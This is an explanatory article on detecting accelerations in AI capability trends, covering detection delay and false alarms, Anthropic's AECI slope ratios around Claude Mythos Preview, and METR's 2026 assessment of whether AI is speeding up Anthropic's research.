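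| Models after the break | Months after the break | Standard error if there was no jump | Standard error if there may have been a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.80 | No estimate possible |
| 2 | 4 | 0.36 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 12 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

A ratio of 2 is at least two standard errors above 1 once the standard error falls to 0.5. That takes four months if the analyst can rule out a jump in level, and eight months otherwise. In practice, analysts also have to estimate the old line and usually the date of the break, so they wait longer.

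### False alarms against delay

Someone watching for an acceleration checks the trend each time a new model comes out. For a given stream of data, a stricter threshold for signaling an acceleration gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay between a real acceleration and the signal.

In the same hypothetical setting, a simple rule raises an alarm whenever a new model lies more than a certain distance above the old trend. The table gives the delays when the pace doubles just after a release.

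| Alarm threshold | Chance of a false alarm per model | Chance of at least one false alarm in three years | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 points above trend | 5% | 60% | 3.6 months |
| 4.7 points above trend | 1% | 17% | 4.5 months |
| 6.2 points above trend | 0.1% | 2% | 5.7 months |

The best threshold depends on what people do when the alarm goes off. A 60% chance of a false alarm is tolerable if the alarm only prompts a closer look at the data, but not if it makes a company halt development. At any threshold, an alarm shows only that a model is above trend, not that the change will last.

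### An artificial doubling of pace

The Rosetta Stone paper tested this on artificial data. Ho and colleagues simulated models whose capabilities rose at a constant rate and then suddenly faster, along with benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily throughout. They generated noisy benchmark scores from these and gave their method only the scores, as with real models. The method estimated each model's capability and fitted two joined lines to the frontier models, with the break date chosen from the data. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the second slope to the first exceeded a threshold, which was 2 in their test on real data.

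They varied the size of the acceleration (2, 4 or 8 times), the noise (from half to four times a baseline level) and the share of models that sped up (25% or all). At baseline noise, the method detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months when all models sped up.

Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference, which is surprising because a larger change should be detectable sooner.

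The method also signalled an acceleration in 38% of the artificial series that had none. This false-positive rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Even if the method detected every real doubling, a detection would multiply the odds of a doubling by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. That would raise a 10% probability to 23%.

The false alarms also make the short delay less impressive, because a method that often signals an acceleration when nothing has changed will also often signal one soon after a real change, partly by luck. This might help explain why the size of the acceleration mattered so little. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and present it as a way to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. They suggest that sequential tests, designed for data that arrive over time, could reduce the false alarms.

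A change in a real trend can go undetected for longer than the simulations suggest. Ho and colleagues found that a straight-line forecast made in September 2024, five months after their estimated break in April, would have slightly underestimated the following year's models. Noise may also be growing, because Kinniment and colleagues concluded in November 2026 that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

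### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic watches for acceleration with an internal version of the ECI, often called the AECI. In some of its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, it fits one line to the data before a breakpoint and another to the data after, then reports the ratio of their slopes. Its criterion for concern is stricter than a high ratio and requires that the pace of progress has doubled, that the doubling has lasted, and that AI caused it.

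For Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026, Anthropic put the breakpoint at the release of one of its own earlier models and gave more than one version:

| Breakpoint | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 points a year | 28.8 points a year | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 points a year | 67.4 points a year | 4.28 |

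Moving the breakpoint about ten weeks later raises the ratio from just under 2 to more than 4. The slope before the break is almost the same in both rows, but the later breakpoint leaves only two months of data for the second line, so Mythos Preview largely determines that line's slope. Neither ratio could show that the faster pace would last, because both depended heavily on the newest model.

Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic also surveyed its staff on how much AI was helping them. Of 18 researchers, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Staff said on average that the model made them four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that even a true fourfold gain would less than double the overall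 pace of progress, since research also depends on computing power. By that reasoning, AI could not explain most of a large ratio.

Surveys of this kind are weak evidence in either direction. METR (2026) had criticised a similar argument in May, in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR thought the report's survey showed little because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI research is fully automated.

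The ratios in later system cards were lower than the highest one for Mythos Preview. According to thezvi, the ratio was about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and the estimated speed-up was at least 1.5 times in the card for Claude Opus 5.5. The ratio should become more stable as more models are released after the break, because each new one has less influence on the slope.

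### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Todd reads Anthropic's chart as showing about six months of progress in two months. The 4.28 ratio implies more, about 8.6 months, because it is the slope of a fitted line rather than the gap between two models.

Others thought Mythos Preview was on trend. Ramez Naam, a critic of several popular AI charts, converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public scale to compare the model with those from OpenAI and Google. The converted score was about 161, close to the 160 or so that Epoch AI's two-line fit, published in December 2025, implies for early April 2026. Todd was told that even 161 was slightly too high, because Anthropic had anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

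These findings conflict less than they seem to. Shifting and stretching scores onto another scale changes both slopes by the same factor, so it can't change the slope ratio for Anthropic's own models. The findings differ because Anthropic's chart compares the model with earlier Claude models, while Naam's compares it with the best models from any company. As Todd mentions, Anthropic could have sped up relative to its own past while the overall frontier kept its pace, if it had been behind and caught up.

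He considers four explanations for the jump on Anthropic's index:

- The score was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up.
- Anthropic increased training compute by an unusually large amount. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. This would bring future progress forward but could not continue at the same rate.
- AI was learning general skills that carry over from shorter tasks to longer ones, so progress on long tasks would keep accelerating.
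- AI was making Anthropic's researchers so productive that progress had become about three times as fast.

Todd found the first two most plausible. To assess the fourth, he used an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that AI had made researchers about 1.6 times as productive. Todd thought this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, far too little to explain the jump.

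The combined revenue of several companies can accelerate even if each grows at a constant rate, because the faster-growing companies make up a rising share of the total. Todd reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 8-fold on an annualised basis in early 2026. Over the period, OpenAI's revenue grew about 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. If one company grows 3.5-fold and the other 10-fold, the total grows 4.8-fold when the faster company has a fifth of the revenue and 6.75-fold when it has half. The changing mix was only part of the cause, because Anthropic's own growth in early 2026 was also well above its usual rate.

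Todd said he would look for further evidence, including whether the next one or two big releases were above trend on the ECI. By that test, the public frontier had not sped up, since the models that set records up to June 2026 stayed close to the forecasts from the December fit. But this result covers only public models, and Anthropic was also training models it had not released.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

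Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to 2.5 full-time staff examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's own list, quoted by thezvi, the material it received included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training-compute figures, records of algorithmic progress, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

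The unreleased models add data points at the recent end of the series, where more were needed. The Indian Express lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished in July, August to September, and September to October. METR dated an unreleased model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. If the chart instead dates released models by their public launch, the newest data points are placed too early relative to the others, which would make recent progress look faster. At 15 points a year, a two-month difference in dating equals 2.5 points of progress.

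METR's main estimate is that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. This is close to the 1.86 ratio that Anthropic calculated in April with its breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5. The agreement suggests that the faster pace continued after Mythos Preview, although both estimates use the same index and some of the same models. Brinsa reports that METR found a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump because of the newer unreleased models.

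The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because it covers measurement error in each model's score but not the choice of models in the fit. When METR varied its assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic made 13 months of progress in a year, and 2.9 would mean nearly three years of progress.

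The result also depends on which companies' models the analyst includes. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the ratio falls to 1.4 when the fit includes models from other developers, as we would expect if the catch-up explanation were correct. METR itself lists Anthropic's unusually slow growth between 2023 and 2025 among the reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration. A low baseline raises the ratio even when the recent pace is ordinary for the field.

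EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) also warns of overfitting, in which developers tune models to the benchmarks and scores rise faster than real ability. The AECI also favours tasks whose answers a computer or grader can check. However, METR thinks it might have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had recently risen further and AECI gains had sometimes understated gains in real-world impact.

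METR based its overall judgement on more than this fit. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor closer to 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR had considered a marked acceleration unlikely, because research usually yields diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing power, so it needed stronger internal evidence to conclude that one had occurred.

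Outsiders can't check most of that evidence. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can examine the published ratio and its interval, but they have to rely on METR's judgement for the overall estimate of about 2.

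### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A steeper slope doesn't show what caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which is evidence that Todd's second explanation doesn't account for the whole period. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

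The 80% matters because Anthropic's criterion concerns progress that AI has caused. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to 1.8 times the old pace. If only AI's share of the increase counts, the total would have to reach 2.25 times the old pace to meet the threshold. Someone who counts the whole acceleration because AI caused most of it would say that Anthropic has already reached the threshold. The uncertainty in both numbers is much larger than the difference between these readings.

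Anthropic employees have estimated a larger effect of AI. In informal polls in October, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, about double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these polls little weight. Todd used a relationship in which a 1.6-fold gain in productivity makes progress 1.2 times as fast. If that relationship is extended as a power law, doubling the overall pace would take roughly a sixfold gain. A reported 12-fold gain would then be consistent with METR's estimate if employees overestimate their gains by a factor of two, but nobody has measured how much they overestimate.

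Brinsa says that Anthropic, in its public August risk report, called the speed-up from AI significant but still short of a doubling. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and judged it more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true factor above 2 plausible. From figures in that version, METR calculated a ratio of 1.97 for one of Anthropic's leading indicators. With intervals as wide as those for the AECI, 1.97 and 2 are indistinguishable, so treating 2 as a dividing line can give a false impression of certainty. METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

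In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's safety policy, it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

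Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including how it measured up to its safety policy.
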